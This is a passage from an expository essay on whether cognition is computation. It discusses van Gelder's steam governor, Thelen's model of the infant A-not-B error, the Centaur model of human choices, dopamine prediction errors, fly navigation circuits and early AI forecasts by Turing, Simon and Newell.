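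Each of these findings has other possible explanations. A child who crosses off empty cups and then prefers the pair with fewer cups left would choose correctly without any inner word for "or". Quilty-Dunn and colleagues rely on the findings taken together, since a single explanation begins to look more likely than a separate one for each. Their evidence makes it difficult to dismiss classical computationalism as obsolete. It is weaker evidence against neural networks, because Lake and Baroni's result suggests that training can produce several of the same properties.

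### A steam governor and an infant's reach

Everyone in the dispute over systematicity assumes that thinking is some kind of computation. The philosopher Tim van Gelder denied this in a 1995 paper, *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?*, using as his main example the governor that regulates a steam engine's speed.

An engine driving machinery should turn at a constant speed although the steam pressure and the load keep changing. A computational solution would measure the speed, compare it with the desired speed, measure the steam pressure, calculate how far to move the throttle, move it, and start again. James Watt's governor does without any of these steps. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged, weighted arms. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and close the throttle, and when it slows down, they drop and open it. This equation describes the arms:

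θ″ = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − rθ′

θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, θ′ is its rate of change and θ″ is its acceleration. The engine's speed is ω, the gearing is n, gravity is g, the arms have length l, and r is friction. Rotation throws the arms outwards, gravity pulls them back and friction stops them swinging for ever. They come to rest where cos θ = g/(l(nω)²). Arms half a metre long rest at about 39 degrees when the spindle turns at 48 revolutions a minute, and at about 57 degrees when it turns at 57 revolutions a minute. In a second equation, the engine's speed depends on the throttle, and therefore on the angle of the arms, so the angle and the engine's speed are always influencing each other.

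Van Gelder argued that the governor has no representations and no separate steps, and that a mind may be more like a governor than a Turing machine. He wanted dynamical models of the mind, and some already existed for human behaviour. People can wag their index fingers in mirror image or in parallel, like windscreen wipers. As they speed up, the parallel pattern suddenly gives way to the mirrored one, and slowing down does not bring it back. The psychologist Scott Kelso and colleagues captured this with a single quantity φ, the difference between the two fingers' positions in their cycles:

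dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

The ratio b/a falls as the fingers move faster. In the parallel pattern, φ is 180 degrees, and a small disturbance dies away if b is more than a quarter of a but grows if b is less. The equation therefore predicts that the fingers will suddenly switch out of this pattern at a critical speed, without any instruction to switch.

Wagging one's fingers requires little thought. The best-known attempt to extend the approach to behaviour that psychologists had explained in terms of concepts concerns an error that Jean Piaget discovered in infants. An experimenter hides a toy at place A several times, and the infant finds it each time. The experimenter then hides it at place B while the infant watches. After a short delay, infants between about 8 and 12 months old often reach for A. Piaget thought they did not yet understand that an object exists independently of what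 they do to find it.

Esther Thelen and colleagues rejected this explanation in *The dynamics of embodiment* (2001). Their model is a field of activation over the possible directions of a reach. The sight of the lids, the cue when the experimenter hides the toy, and a memory of earlier reaches add activation to the field. Activation in one direction raises activation in neighbouring directions and lowers it in distant ones. The infant reaches wherever activation is highest at the end of the delay.

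In a simplified example with invented numbers, the cue at B starts at strength 10 and halves every second, while the memory of reaching to A stays at 3. After one second the cue is at 5, so the infant correctly reaches to B. After two seconds it has fallen to 2.5, below the strength of the memory, so the infant reaches to A by mistake. In the full model, older infants succeed because activation in their field is strong enough to sustain itself after the cue has gone.

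The model accounts for several facts that Piaget's theory has trouble explaining. The error depends on a delay, which should not change what infants understand about objects. *Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task* reports that 10-month-olds made more errors after a five-second delay than with no delay. Infants also make the error when there is no toy and the experimenter only waves the lids. They often stop making it if they sit for the A trials and someone stands them up before the B trial, as one would expect if the memory of A is a memory of moving the arm from a particular posture.

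It also predicted, surprisingly, that infants too young to form a stable memory of their earlier reaches would do better than older ones, because no such memory would pull them back to A. Thelen's group tested infants of about five months and found that they reached correctly where eight-month-olds went wrong.

This is impressive, but it does not rule out other explanations. The psychologist Adele Diamond attributed the error to weak memory for B combined with weak control over the habit of reaching for A, which also explains the effect of the delay. Psychologists still largely use these terms. *Executive functioning in the first 24 months*, a 2026 review, describes the task as one of the most widely used measures of infants' working memory and inhibitory control. Thelen's model predicts more precisely than Diamond's when the error will occur, and it explains the effect of posture, which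 a general weakness of control does not.

### Time, continuity and the body

Van Gelder objected that a computation specifies the order of its steps but not how long they take, whereas thinking happens in real time. Computationalists can point out that Sternberg's theory of memory is about durations, but he had to measure the 38 milliseconds per digit because that number doesn't follow from the idea of comparing digits. The equations of a dynamical model include timing, which is an advantage in explaining reaching and coordination, where a movement made at the wrong moment fails.

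The reply about continuity is stronger. Van Gelder contrasted dynamical systems with digital computers, which move between separate states in separate steps. But analogue computers and many neural networks work with smoothly varying quantities, and the broader versions of computationalism count them as computing. Townsend himself, with Jerome Busemeyer, built a model of decision-making in which a person's preferences drift continuously until one of them crosses a threshold. It is as dynamical as Kelso's model, but the quantities that drive it stand for possible gains and losses, so it is also a model of how people process information. A digital computer can approximate the equations of any such model, but it can also approximate the equations for a storm, so this is not enough to support computationalism. Computationalists need to show that the system uses some of its states to stand for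 something.

William Bechtel argued in 1998 that even the governor has representations. The arms' angle varies with the engine's speed, and the throttle responds to the angle, so the angle stands in for the speed. Van Gelder thought that the relationship between the arms and the engine was too intricate to call representation, since each affects the other all the time. But a thermometer that slightly cools the soup it is measuring still indicates the soup's temperature. In *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015), a psychologist who had long favoured van Gelder's governor argument admitted that Bechtel might be right on one point. However, if something as simple as a governor has representations, then finding them in a brain is no great discovery.

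Thelen's field can be treated the same way. Its activation peaks at a direction, persists after the cue has gone and guides the reach, which is much of what cognitive scientists mean by a memory of where something is.

The body raises a separate problem, because it may do work that computationalists assign to the brain. Embodied cognition is the view that thinking depends on the body and its surroundings as well as on the brain. Its standard example is a fielder catching a high ball. In his argument about the Chinese room, Copeland supposed that parts of the brain solve the equations of the ball's flight. *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* describes ways to catch the ball without solving them. Without air resistance, a ball that lands after T seconds is at height ½gt(T − t) after t seconds, and its horizontal distance from the landing point is v(T − t), where v is its horizontal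 speed. For a fielder standing at that point, the tangent of the upward viewing angle is the height divided by the distance, or gt/2v, which grows at a constant rate. If the tangent's growth speeds up, the ball will land behind the fielder, and if it slows down, the ball will land in front. A fielder who moves so that the growth stays constant will reach the landing point without predicting where it is.

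Here the relation between the fielder and the ball replaces an inner simulation of its flight, but not every inner process, since the fielder still has to detect a change in a rate and adjust their running in response. Computationalists can accept the discovery as showing that the problem the brain has to solve, which Marr's top level describes, is easier than they thought.

Enactivists, in the tradition of *The Embodied Mind* (1991) by Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch, go further and hold that cognition is something a living creature does in dealing with its surroundings, not a process of constructing an inner picture of them. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin hold that basic perception and action involve no representations. Their account is most persuasive where the relevant things can be seen and touched. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio argued in 1994 that some abilities are "representation-hungry"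 because they concern what is absent, merely possible or abstract. Examples include choosing a birthday present for someone in another country and answering "zup fep". No current stimulus determines the right answer, so something inside the person has to stand in for what is missing. Enactivists usually answer that people acquire these abilities through language and shared practices. That may be true, but it does not explain what goes on in someone silently planning a journey.

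### A network that predicts people

Cognitive scientists have usually built a separate model for each task, which makes it hard to compare general approaches. Marcel Binz and colleagues tried to build one model for all tasks in *Centaur* (2024), published in *Nature* in 2025. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments in ordinary language, including the instructions and what each participant did. The experiments included about 60,000 people and more than 10 million responses. The researchers then used these transcripts to further train Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters that Meta had already trained on general text.

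The researchers tested Centaur on participants whose data it had not seen. The score measures how unexpected people's choices were under the model's predictions, so lower is better and a perfect prediction scores zero. Centaur averaged 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the unadjusted Llama and 0.56 for specialised models that psychologists had designed for each task. Roughly speaking, Centaur gave the choice a person went on to make a probability of 64 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for Llama and 57 per cent for the specialised models. It beat the specialised models in almost every experiment. It also did well on some tasks outside its training, and when the story around a task changed, for example from spaceships to magic carpets.

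Binz and colleagues called Centaur a step towards a unified theory of cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects to inferring similar mechanisms from matching behaviour, and suggests that hidden regularities in the data may partly explain Centaur's success. Wei Liu and Nai Ding tested a similar idea by replacing a task's instructions with an instruction always to choose one particular option. Centaur's predictions still leaned towards the choices people had made under the original instructions, which suggests that it was relying on patterns in the responses rather than understanding the task. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues gave Centaur a memory test in which people recall about seven digits, and it recalled 256. Sternberg never asked his participants to remember more than six, and he studied them because of the limits on what they could do.

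*Not Even Wrong* (2025) credits Centaur with useful contributions, above all a large collection of data in a common format, but argues that predicting behaviour can't fully explain it. For example, someone with a long record of high water in a harbour can predict next month's tides very accurately without knowing about the moon's gravity. The record doesn't explain why there are tides, and it wouldn't help predict them in a harbour on another planet. An explanation of human choices should let us work out what would change if people had less time, a poorer memory or a different goal, and why.

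Centaur can still help researchers find explanations. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) describes how researchers have used it to improve a simpler model that people can understand, which provides the explanation. They look for responses that Centaur predicts and the simpler model does not, revise the simpler model, and repeat until it predicts almost as well as Centaur. Researchers use Centaur's score to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable, and so how much remains to be explained.

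Centaur's success gives little support to computationalism itself, because a computer can also predict processes that aren't computational, such as the weather. It is better evidence of how regular human choices are than of the process that produces them.

### Computation and its absence

Experiments like these regularly eliminate particular models. Behavioural evidence against computation in general is much harder to get, because experimenters have only a finite record of what people did and when, measured with limited precision, and some program will reproduce any such record. Thelen's group had to run their own model on a computer to find out what it predicted. Evidence that people reliably do something uncomputable would count against computation in general, but no finite set of answers could establish that they do, as the debate over Gödel's theorem suggests.

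A good fit also cannot prove that people compute, as Centaur illustrates. But many behavioural experiments together can make the explanatory claim more or less likely. If models without internal representations predicted reasoning and conversation as well as Thelen's model predicts reaching, psychologists would have good reason to think that computation was not an important part of the explanation. So far, the dynamical models that come closest to doing without representations are strongest on movement and coordination, and much weaker on thoughts about absent things.

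Where the two kinds of model predict the same behaviour, experiments on that behaviour cannot show whether some inner state functions as a representation. An engineer could test this in the governor by disconnecting the arms from the throttle, but for an infant's reach the equivalent evidence has to come from the nervous system.

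## Recordings and simulations of nervous systems

A computational model of behaviour contains internal quantities, such as the amount of reward an animal expects. Response times seldom show whether anything in the brain corresponds to these quantities, but neuroscientists can look for them in the activity of nerve cells. They can then interfere with those cells and see whether the rest of the system changes as the model predicts. The models that have come closest to passing this test describe how animals learn to expect rewards and how a fruit fly keeps track of its direction of travel.

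### Dopamine and the error in predicting reward

Dopamine is a chemical that certain cells in the midbrain release across large parts of the brain. In the 1980s and 1990s Wolfram Schultz recorded from single dopamine cells in monkeys. In one task, a monkey received a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. At first most of the cells fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If no juice came, their firing fell below its usual rate at the time the juice should have arrived. That was more than a second after the light, and no sight or sound marked the time.

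The computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto had meanwhile devised a way for a program to learn predictions, drawing on experiments with animals. One such experiment shows an effect known as blocking. A rat learns that a light means food, and the experimenter then sounds a tone together with the light. The rat learns nothing about the tone, apparently because the food no longer comes as a surprise. In Sutton and Barto's method, temporal difference learning, the learner keeps a prediction V of the reward still to come and corrects it at every moment:

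δ = r + γV(now) − V(before)

V(before) ← V(before) + αδ

Here r is the reward that has just arrived, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less, and α sets the speed of learning. δ is the reward prediction error, which is positive if things turn out better than expected, zero if they turn out as expected, and negative if they turn out worse. The learner uses each new prediction to correct the one before it, so it does not have to wait until the end to find out how good a prediction was.

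Peter Dayan, a computational neuroscientist, realised that Schultz's cells behaved like this error signal, according to the British Neuroscience Association. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) developed the comparison. In a simplified example of how the error moves, a first light comes on, then a second light, then juice worth 1. Each light has its own prediction, which starts at zero and lasts only until the next event is due. γ is 1 and α is 0.5.

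| Trial | Error at first light | Error at second light | Error at juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| After long training | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained, but no juice | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Trained, but no second light | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The juice is completely unexpected on trial 1, and the resulting error raises the prediction at the second light to 0.5. On trial 2 the second light therefore produces a positive error, which raises the prediction at the first light. Eventually only the first light produces an error, because nothing predicts it. The row without juice shows the same pattern as Schultz's recordings. The last row corresponds to a prediction by Schultz and colleagues that the cells would fall quiet when a missing second light should have appeared.

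Most of the recordings were made before the theory was proposed, so their agreement with it was weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been. Later experiments tested the theory more strictly. When juice came half a second earlier or later than usual, the cells responded to it again. A group led by Elizabeth Steinberg used optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen cells respond to light, to switch on rats' dopamine cells in a blocking experiment. The rats learned about a cue they would otherwise have ignored, as they should if the burst acts as an error signal. Other researchers briefly inhibited the cells and produced the effect of a disappointing outcome. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes the basic finding as one of the most replicated in neuroscience.

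### Disputes over what dopamine signals

The same review lists results that the original model cannot explain. Only 55 to 80 per cent of the cells in the early recordings showed the pattern, and dopamine cells that connect to different regions behave differently. In 2013 researchers found that dopamine in one region rises steadily as a rat approaches a reward it fully expects, although an expected reward should produce no error. Samuel Gershman showed that the model produces such a ramp if value rises more and more steeply near the goal.

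Other findings suggest that dopamine signals errors in predicting more than reward. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) reports that as rats learned, without reward, that one neutral cue followed another, their dopamine release matched errors in predicting the second cue. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, experimenters stimulated dopamine cells while rats were learning. The rats learned which event followed which cue, but the cues did not become valuable in themselves, contrary to what the original model implies.

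A group led by Vijay Namboodiri has proposed a more radical alternative, in which animals learn backwards. When a reward arrives, the animal updates its estimate of how often the cue comes before the reward, and then converts this into a forecast with Bayes' rule:

p(reward | cue) = p(cue | reward) × p(reward) / p(cue)

Suppose a light came before 9 of the last 10 rewards but came on 30 times in all. The forecast is 0.9 × 10/30, or 0.3, which is right because 9 of the 30 lights led to a reward. The two parts of the formula cover the same stretch of the past only if the animal learns more from each reward when rewards are rare.

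Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, tested this on thirsty mice that heard a tone before each drop of sugar water. Mice with a minute between trials needed about 94 trials to learn, and mice with ten minutes needed about 9, so both groups trained for roughly an hour and a half. The dopamine response to the tone also appeared in about a tenth as many trials in the ten-minute group. The standard model treats the speed of learning as an adjustable constant, and no setting that Burke and colleagues tried reproduced this proportion, whereas the backward-looking model did. The proportional rule was less accurate for mice with an hour between trials, which needed 3.6 trials rather than the predicted 1.3.

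In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) found that extra rewards that came without warning weakened both the mice's response to the original cue and the dopamine response, but extra rewards that followed a different cue did not. They took this as support for forward-looking prediction errors. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that mice may treat two cues for the same reward as alike, which would protect the original association.

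Both competing models of dopamine use equations that specify which quantity the brain computes and from what information, so evidence for either would support a computational explanation of this kind of learning.

### How a fruit fly adds directions

An insect in a side wind may face north while it travels north-east. To find its way back, it needs to know its direction of travel relative to landmarks, which it can work out from the direction it faces and the way the scene moves past its eyes. In fruit flies, compass cells form a ring, and the position of the active patch shows which way the fly is facing.

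*Building an allocentric travelling direction signal via vector computation* (Lyu, Abbott and Maimon, 2022) reports a second patch of activity, in the hΔB cells, that follows the direction of travel. The researchers held flies in place but left their wings free to beat. A bright dot that moved as the fly steered served as a distant landmark, and a field of dimmer dots streamed past to simulate travel in one of six directions. The second patch shifted away from the compass patch by about the angle between the direction the fly was facing and its simulated direction of travel.

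The circuit does this with four other groups of cells, each carrying a copy of the compass signal. Activity across each group forms a smooth wave. The position of its peak gives a direction and its height gives a length, so each group represents an arrow. Adding two waves cell by cell produces the wave for the sum of their arrows. The wiring turns the four arrows to 45 and 135 degrees on either side of the fly's nose, and visual motion sets their lengths.

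Suppose a fly faces east, which is 90 degrees clockwise from north, and drifts 30 degrees to the right of its nose. The lengths below are invented. Each is a baseline of 1 plus the cosine of the angle between the drift and the arrow.

| Arrow, relative to the nose | Arrow, relative to north | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 45° right | 135° | 1.97 |
| 45° left | 45° | 1.26 |
| 135° right | 225° | 0.74 |
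| 135° left | 315° | 0.03 |

The four arrows add up to one that points 120 degrees from north, which is the fly's true direction of travel.

As early as 1991, theorists suggested that brains might add arrows in the form of waves. Thomas Stone and colleagues proposed in 2017 that this region of the bee's brain does so, so in this case the theory came before the discovery. Lyu and colleagues measured the heights of the four waves, added them as the theory required, and obtained the position of the hΔB patch without adjusting anything to fit.

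When they also blocked the output of the compass cells, the travel signal no longer followed the landmark. Silencing the two backward-pointing groups brought the travel signal closer to the compass signal. Exciting those groups, or inhibiting the two forward-pointing groups, made the travel signal point backwards. For technical reasons, the researchers tracked the signal in a neighbouring cell type in these experiments, and in most of them they had to exclude about 70 per cent of the flies for flying poorly. *Transforming representations of movement from body- to world-centric space* (Lu, Behbahani and colleagues, 2022), a parallel study that shared two researchers with the first, found the same arrangement in walking flies. It also showed that disturbing the forward-pointing cells impaired the flies' ability to keep track of their path.

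The vector model is more than a useful simulation, because each arrow in it corresponds to a separate group of cells. When experimenters lengthened or shortened an arrow in the living brain, the result changed as the arithmetic predicts. This is about as direct as evidence for the explanatory claim gets, but it concerns steering in an insect, and nobody has traced a step of human reasoning in comparable detail.

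### Simulating whole nervous systems

John White, Eileen Southgate, Nichol Thomson and Sydney Brenner published a wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986, after years of tracing its cells through microscope images. Although the adult hermaphrodite has only 302 neurons, nobody can still predict everything the worm does from the diagram.

One reason is that the wiring diagram shows which cells connect, but not how strongly or whether a connection excites or inhibits. In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues stimulated neurons in the worm's head one after another and watched how the others responded. The responses differed from what the wiring suggested, partly because some signals travel as chemicals that spread beyond the connections. A map of the measured responses predicted the worm's spontaneous brain activity better than the wiring did.

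The most detailed recent simulation of the worm is BAAIWorm, which a group in Beijing published in 2024. It includes 136 of the worm's neurons, with realistic shapes, and the researchers adjusted the connections until the simulated activity resembled recordings from real worms. The network drives a simulated body through fluid, and the body zigzags towards food much as a worm does. This reproduces one behaviour, and a model with so many adjustable connections can reproduce a behaviour without working the way the worm's nervous system does.

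Simulations of the fruit fly brain have been more informative, even though it has some 140,000 neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues published one in 2024 that covers nearly the whole brain. Every model neuron follows the same simple rule, adding up its inputs and firing when the total passes a threshold. The strength of a connection depends on the number of contact points in the wiring diagram. When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing cells, the activity spread to neurons that respond to sugar in real flies and to those that make the fly extend its mouthparts. They then used the model to predict which other neurons would trigger feeding, and confirmed predictions by activating those neurons in living flies.

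In the same year, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a network with the connections of the fly's visual system and set the unknown properties of its cells by training it to detect motion. The trained network's cells responded to images much as the real cells had in 26 earlier studies. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected Shiu's brain model to a simulated body, which walked to food, ate, and cleaned its antennae. A few of the model's output neurons triggered ready-made movement routines, so the model selected actions more than it controlled the limbs.

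The fly results show that a wiring diagram and a simple rule can predict short routes from the senses to movement. Shiu's model neurons are silent until stimulated, and the model leaves out learning, hunger and fatigue. A good simulation of a storm also predicts some things and leaves out others, so neither the successes nor the gaps decide whether nervous systems compute. The confirmed predictions about interventions matter more, because they show that the fly's brain uses the simulated route from taste to feeding.

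### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording asked in 2017 whether the usual methods of neuroscience could explain a system that people already understand. They simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s microprocessor with 3,510 transistors, as it started up the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They treated the transistors as neurons and the games as behaviour.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulated chip running three video games. The researchers had a complete wiring diagram and could record from every transistor at once. They removed transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Nearly half of the removals made no difference and a similar number disabled all three games, but some disabled only one. The transistors that only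 Donkey Kong needed carry out small general operations, though a careless researcher might conclude that they were specific to that game. A few transistors also seemed to respond to the brightness of the latest point on the screen, which had nothing to do with their real function. None of the methods revealed how the chip fetches and carries out instructions.

The chip certainly computes, so the failure of these methods to find a computation in a brain is poor evidence that there is none. The study gives equally good reason not to treat a correlation between a cell and a stimulus as the discovery of a computation. Brains may be easier to analyse than chips in some respects, since neurons are more varied and specialised than transistors. But the criticism does not apply to the fly experiment, mainly because Lyu and colleagues began with an exact hypothesis about the whole circuit and tested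 what each part contributed, which Jonas and Kording's methods did not do.

### Whether brains are the right kind of thing

Some critics think that brains differ from computers in ways that rule out neural computation. In *The Resilience of Computationalism*, Piccinini responds to several of them, arguing that some cite a feature that is irrelevant to whether something computes and that the others rely on too vague an idea of computation.

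The oldest objection is that brains are analogue and computers digital. Piccinini points out that in a loose sense everything is analogue, including a laptop, because engineers describe its circuits with quantities that vary smoothly. In the strict sense, an analogue computer operates on such quantities, whereas neurons communicate mostly in pulses that either occur or do not. He admits that brains have no equivalent of a computer's clock, which divides its activity into steps, but some artificial networks that compute have none either. In 2013 he and Sonya Bahar concluded that neural computation is a third kind, neither digital nor analogue. This answer makes computationalism easier to defend but harder to test, so it matters a good deal what Piccinini thinks all three kinds have in common.

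Van Gelder objects that a computation specifies no timing. Piccinini replies that the equations of a dynamical model do not specify seconds either until somebody chooses a time scale, and that computer designers constantly have to worry about timing. A related objection is that neurons fire without any input. Piccinini answers that most interesting computations depend on internal states as well as inputs, though he grants that spontaneous firing may not be quite the same thing as an internal state.

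Brains also use chemical signals, such as hormones. Piccinini sees no reason why a chemical could not carry a computation, since engineers have built computers from gears and from DNA. If some chemical process is not computational, a critic still has to show that it operates at the level where the brain is supposed to compute. Computers regulate their temperature, for example, but that is not part of their calculations. The worm's diffusing chemical signals therefore count against models based on wiring alone, but they do not by themselves refute the computational theory. The same reasoning applies to electric fields. Costas Anastassiou and colleagues showed in 2011 that weak fields, like those that brains generate, can shift when neighbouring neurons fire. A model that ignores this may be wrong, but a field that changes a neuron's timing can be another input to the computation.

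Metabolism is harder to set aside. Philipp Haueis and David Colaço argued in 2025 that models of cognition should take account of how the brain obtains and spends energy. In a 2022 experiment, Zahid Padamsey and colleagues restricted the food of mice and found that neurons in the visual cortex used about 29 per cent less energy at their connections. The neurons also became less selective about the angle of a line, and the mice got worse at telling similar angles apart. Piccinini's test for chemical signals applies here too. A laptop in battery-saving mode still computes, but explaining why it has slowed down requires mentioning the battery. Similarly, a computational theory can explain what the brain computes while energy explains why it computes less precisely, as long as the two parts of the explanation can be separated.

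Rosa Cao, who raised the problem of nitric oxide for silicon neurons, argued in 2022 that we cannot assume a neuron's function is separable from its material. What a neuron does may depend so closely on what it is made of that nothing else could do the same job. This bears directly on the mechanistic account, on which a system computes only if its processes respond to differences between states and not to the states' material. Piccinini and Bahar argue that light, sound and pressure all reach the brain as trains of pulses, and that later processing depends on the rate and timing of the pulses. Their argument is good for communication between distant neurons but less convincing for what happens inside a cell or in the fluid around it. Cao's view threatens the sufficiency claim more than the explanatory claim, because a computation that only living neurons can carry out might still explain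 what those neurons do.

Romain Brette, a theoretical neuroscientist, objects to the idea that neurons encode things. In a 2019 paper he considered the standard experiment, in which a researcher shows an animal lines at various angles and finds that the number of pulses from a neuron varies with the angle. The number also varies with contrast, so a cell might fire 20 times for both a faint vertical line and a bright tilted one. The researcher can read the angle from the count only by keeping the contrast fixed, and the rest of the brain cannot rely on the contrast being fixed. Brette added that pulses are events that affect other cells, which in turn affect the first, whereas a code suggests a message passing along a line. In *Brains beyond computers*, he traces the mistake to the assumption that organisms are machines, which somebody designs for a purpose.

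In *Cognition Without Neural Representation*, Hipólito (2022) similarly argues that information and representation are properties of scientists' models, and that scientists are not justified in assuming that the brain has them too. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta likewise worries that neuroscientists mistake their simplifications for the brain itself. Hipólito prefers models that describe how brain regions influence one another over time.

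Piccinini would reply to both that his definition of computation does not mention codes or meanings, so a system can compute even if its states represent nothing. He also accepts that computational explanations often presuppose a separate account of how states get their content. Evidence from the fly answers them more directly, because the fly's travel signal depends on where the active patch lies, and other cells respond to that position whether or not an experimenter interprets it. Brette's warning still applies to the many studies that stop after finding a correlation.

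### Findings that could refute the explanatory claim

The explanatory claim covers only *most* mental capacities, so one capacity that worked in some other way would not refute it. More evidence that neural signals are continuous, chemical or spontaneous would not refute it either, because a process can have all these features and still compute.

Cao's argument could do the most damage to the computational theory if evidence extended it. Suppose researchers found, for one capacity after another, that the same pattern of signals led to different results depending on the detailed chemistry of the cells, and that no manageable list of further signals made the results predictable. A description in terms of states and rules would then leave out what mattered, and only the biochemistry would explain the behaviour. The roundworm is a good animal in which to test this, since researchers can study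 all its neurons. So far the evidence points the other way, because Randi's group improved its predictions by measuring more of the signals between cells.

Brette's point about context could also become a refutation. Laura Driscoll and colleagues reported in 2017 that cells in the parietal cortex of mice changed what they responded to over weeks, while the mice kept performing the same task well. Computationalists can suppose that the pattern across many cells stays usable, or that the cells receiving it adjust. If researchers showed that neither was true, and that this was normal in the brain, it would be hard to say which states the brain supposedly computes with.

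The computational theory could also lose to a better rival. To be that rival, dynamical models of the kind Hipólito favours would have to predict the effects of interfering with particular cells, as the vector model did in the fly. They would have to do so for memory, language and planning, without using any quantity that stands for something else. No such model exists yet. But computationalists have traced very few capacities as closely as the fly's steering, so neither side has evidence this good for most human mental abilities.

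## What machines built to think have shown

The founders of computationalism had a more direct test in mind than recording from nerve cells. They wanted to build a machine and see whether it could do what people do. Several also predicted when machines would succeed, so we can check their forecasts.

### What the founders expected, and when it happened

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game now known as the Turing test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and must decide which is the person. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a memory of about 10^9 binary digits (125 megabytes) would play so well that an average interrogator would be right no more than 70 per cent of the time after five minutes.

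In November 1957 Herbert Simon gave a talk to operations researchers that he had written with Allen Newell. It was published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) and made four predictions for the next ten years. In 1965 Simon went further and wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do.

| Forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion | 1967 | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997 |
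| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1967 | A program settled the Robbins problem, a question in algebra from the 1930s, in 1996 |
| A computer will write music that critics value | 1967 | No clear date; in 1997 an audience mistook a program's piece for Bach |
| Most psychological theories will be programs, or statements about programs | 1967 | Has not happened |
| Machines will be able to do any work a man can do | 1985 | Has not happened, least of all for manual work |
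| Interrogators will be wrong at least 30 per cent of the time | About 2000 | 2014 or 2025, depending on how strict the test is |

Counting the Robbins proof as a match for the second prediction is generous. Sullivan (1997), in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, points out that the program proved the theorem but did not discover it, since a mathematician had posed the problem. The 2014 date in the last row is also generous. That year, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy fooled a third of 30 judges, who could attribute its odd answers to age and poor English.

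None of this happened on time. Whether that counts against computationalism depends on where the dates came from. In the address, which Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes at length, Simon and Newell based them on recent work and the speed of progress. One program had learned to tell an A from an O, another proved theorems in logic, another designed small electric motors, and a computer in Illinois composed music that a "competent judge" had found interesting. They admitted that successful programs were still very few, and they were extrapolating from that handful. The idea that thinking is computation doesn't imply how much memory thinking needs or how long it will take to find the right program. The missed dates show that Simon and Newell badly underestimated the difficulty. Simon disagreed. When a computer scientist asked him about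 the chess prediction, in the emails between Rapaport and Simon (1998), he called the four forecasts "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again.

### The physical symbol system hypothesis

In 1976 Newell and Simon published the theory behind their optimism. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that builds expressions out of physical patterns, called symbols, and can copy, change and destroy those expressions. An expression can stand for an object or be an instruction that the machine carries out. Any ordinary computer is a physical symbol system. Newell and Simon hypothesised that being such a system is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligent action. In other words, anything with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system, and a large enough system of this kind can be organised to act with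 general intelligence.

Newell and Simon treated the physical symbol system hypothesis as an empirical claim, like the biologists' doctrine that living things consist of cells. They looked to artificial intelligence for evidence that symbol systems are sufficient for intelligent action, and to psychology for evidence that they are necessary. Because the hypothesis is about action, it is weaker than the claim that the right computation is sufficient for having a mind.

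The "sufficient" half of Newell and Simon's hypothesis has done well. Ordinary computers now hold conversations, write programs and prove theorems, and no other kind of machine has come close. But they do it differently from Newell and Simon's programs, in which a programmer chose symbols to stand for things such as a chess piece or a logical formula. In a neural network, the computer manipulates numbers that give the strengths of connections, and nobody decided what any one of them should stand for. A defender can answer that the hypothesis doesn't specify which symbols a machine should have. This defense saves the hypothesis but weakens it to something close to the claim that *some* program would work.

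Newell and Simon's claim that intelligence requires a symbol system is harder to judge than their claim that such a system is sufficient for it. Language models read and write words, which are symbols, and often write out intermediate steps before answering. Training may also produce something symbol-like inside them. But nobody had to build in the structured symbols that Newell and Simon thought essential, which weakens their case that brains must have them.

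### Dreyfus's argument against rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued from the mid-1960s, when most researchers expected quick success, that the whole approach was mistaken. His argument in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) is roughly as follows. Suppose a program has the rule that a customer who has been served should pay. A customer may refuse if the food is burnt, so the programmer adds an exception. But a customer who complains after eating all of it should probably pay anyway, unless perhaps they ate it out of politeness. Each new rule applies only in certain circumstances, and recognising those circumstances takes another rule. Dreyfus held that people escape this regress because they do not start from isolated facts. They have bodies, needs and habits, so a situation already makes sense to them before they reason about it. He thought this background was a set of skills that nobody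 could write out as a list of beliefs.

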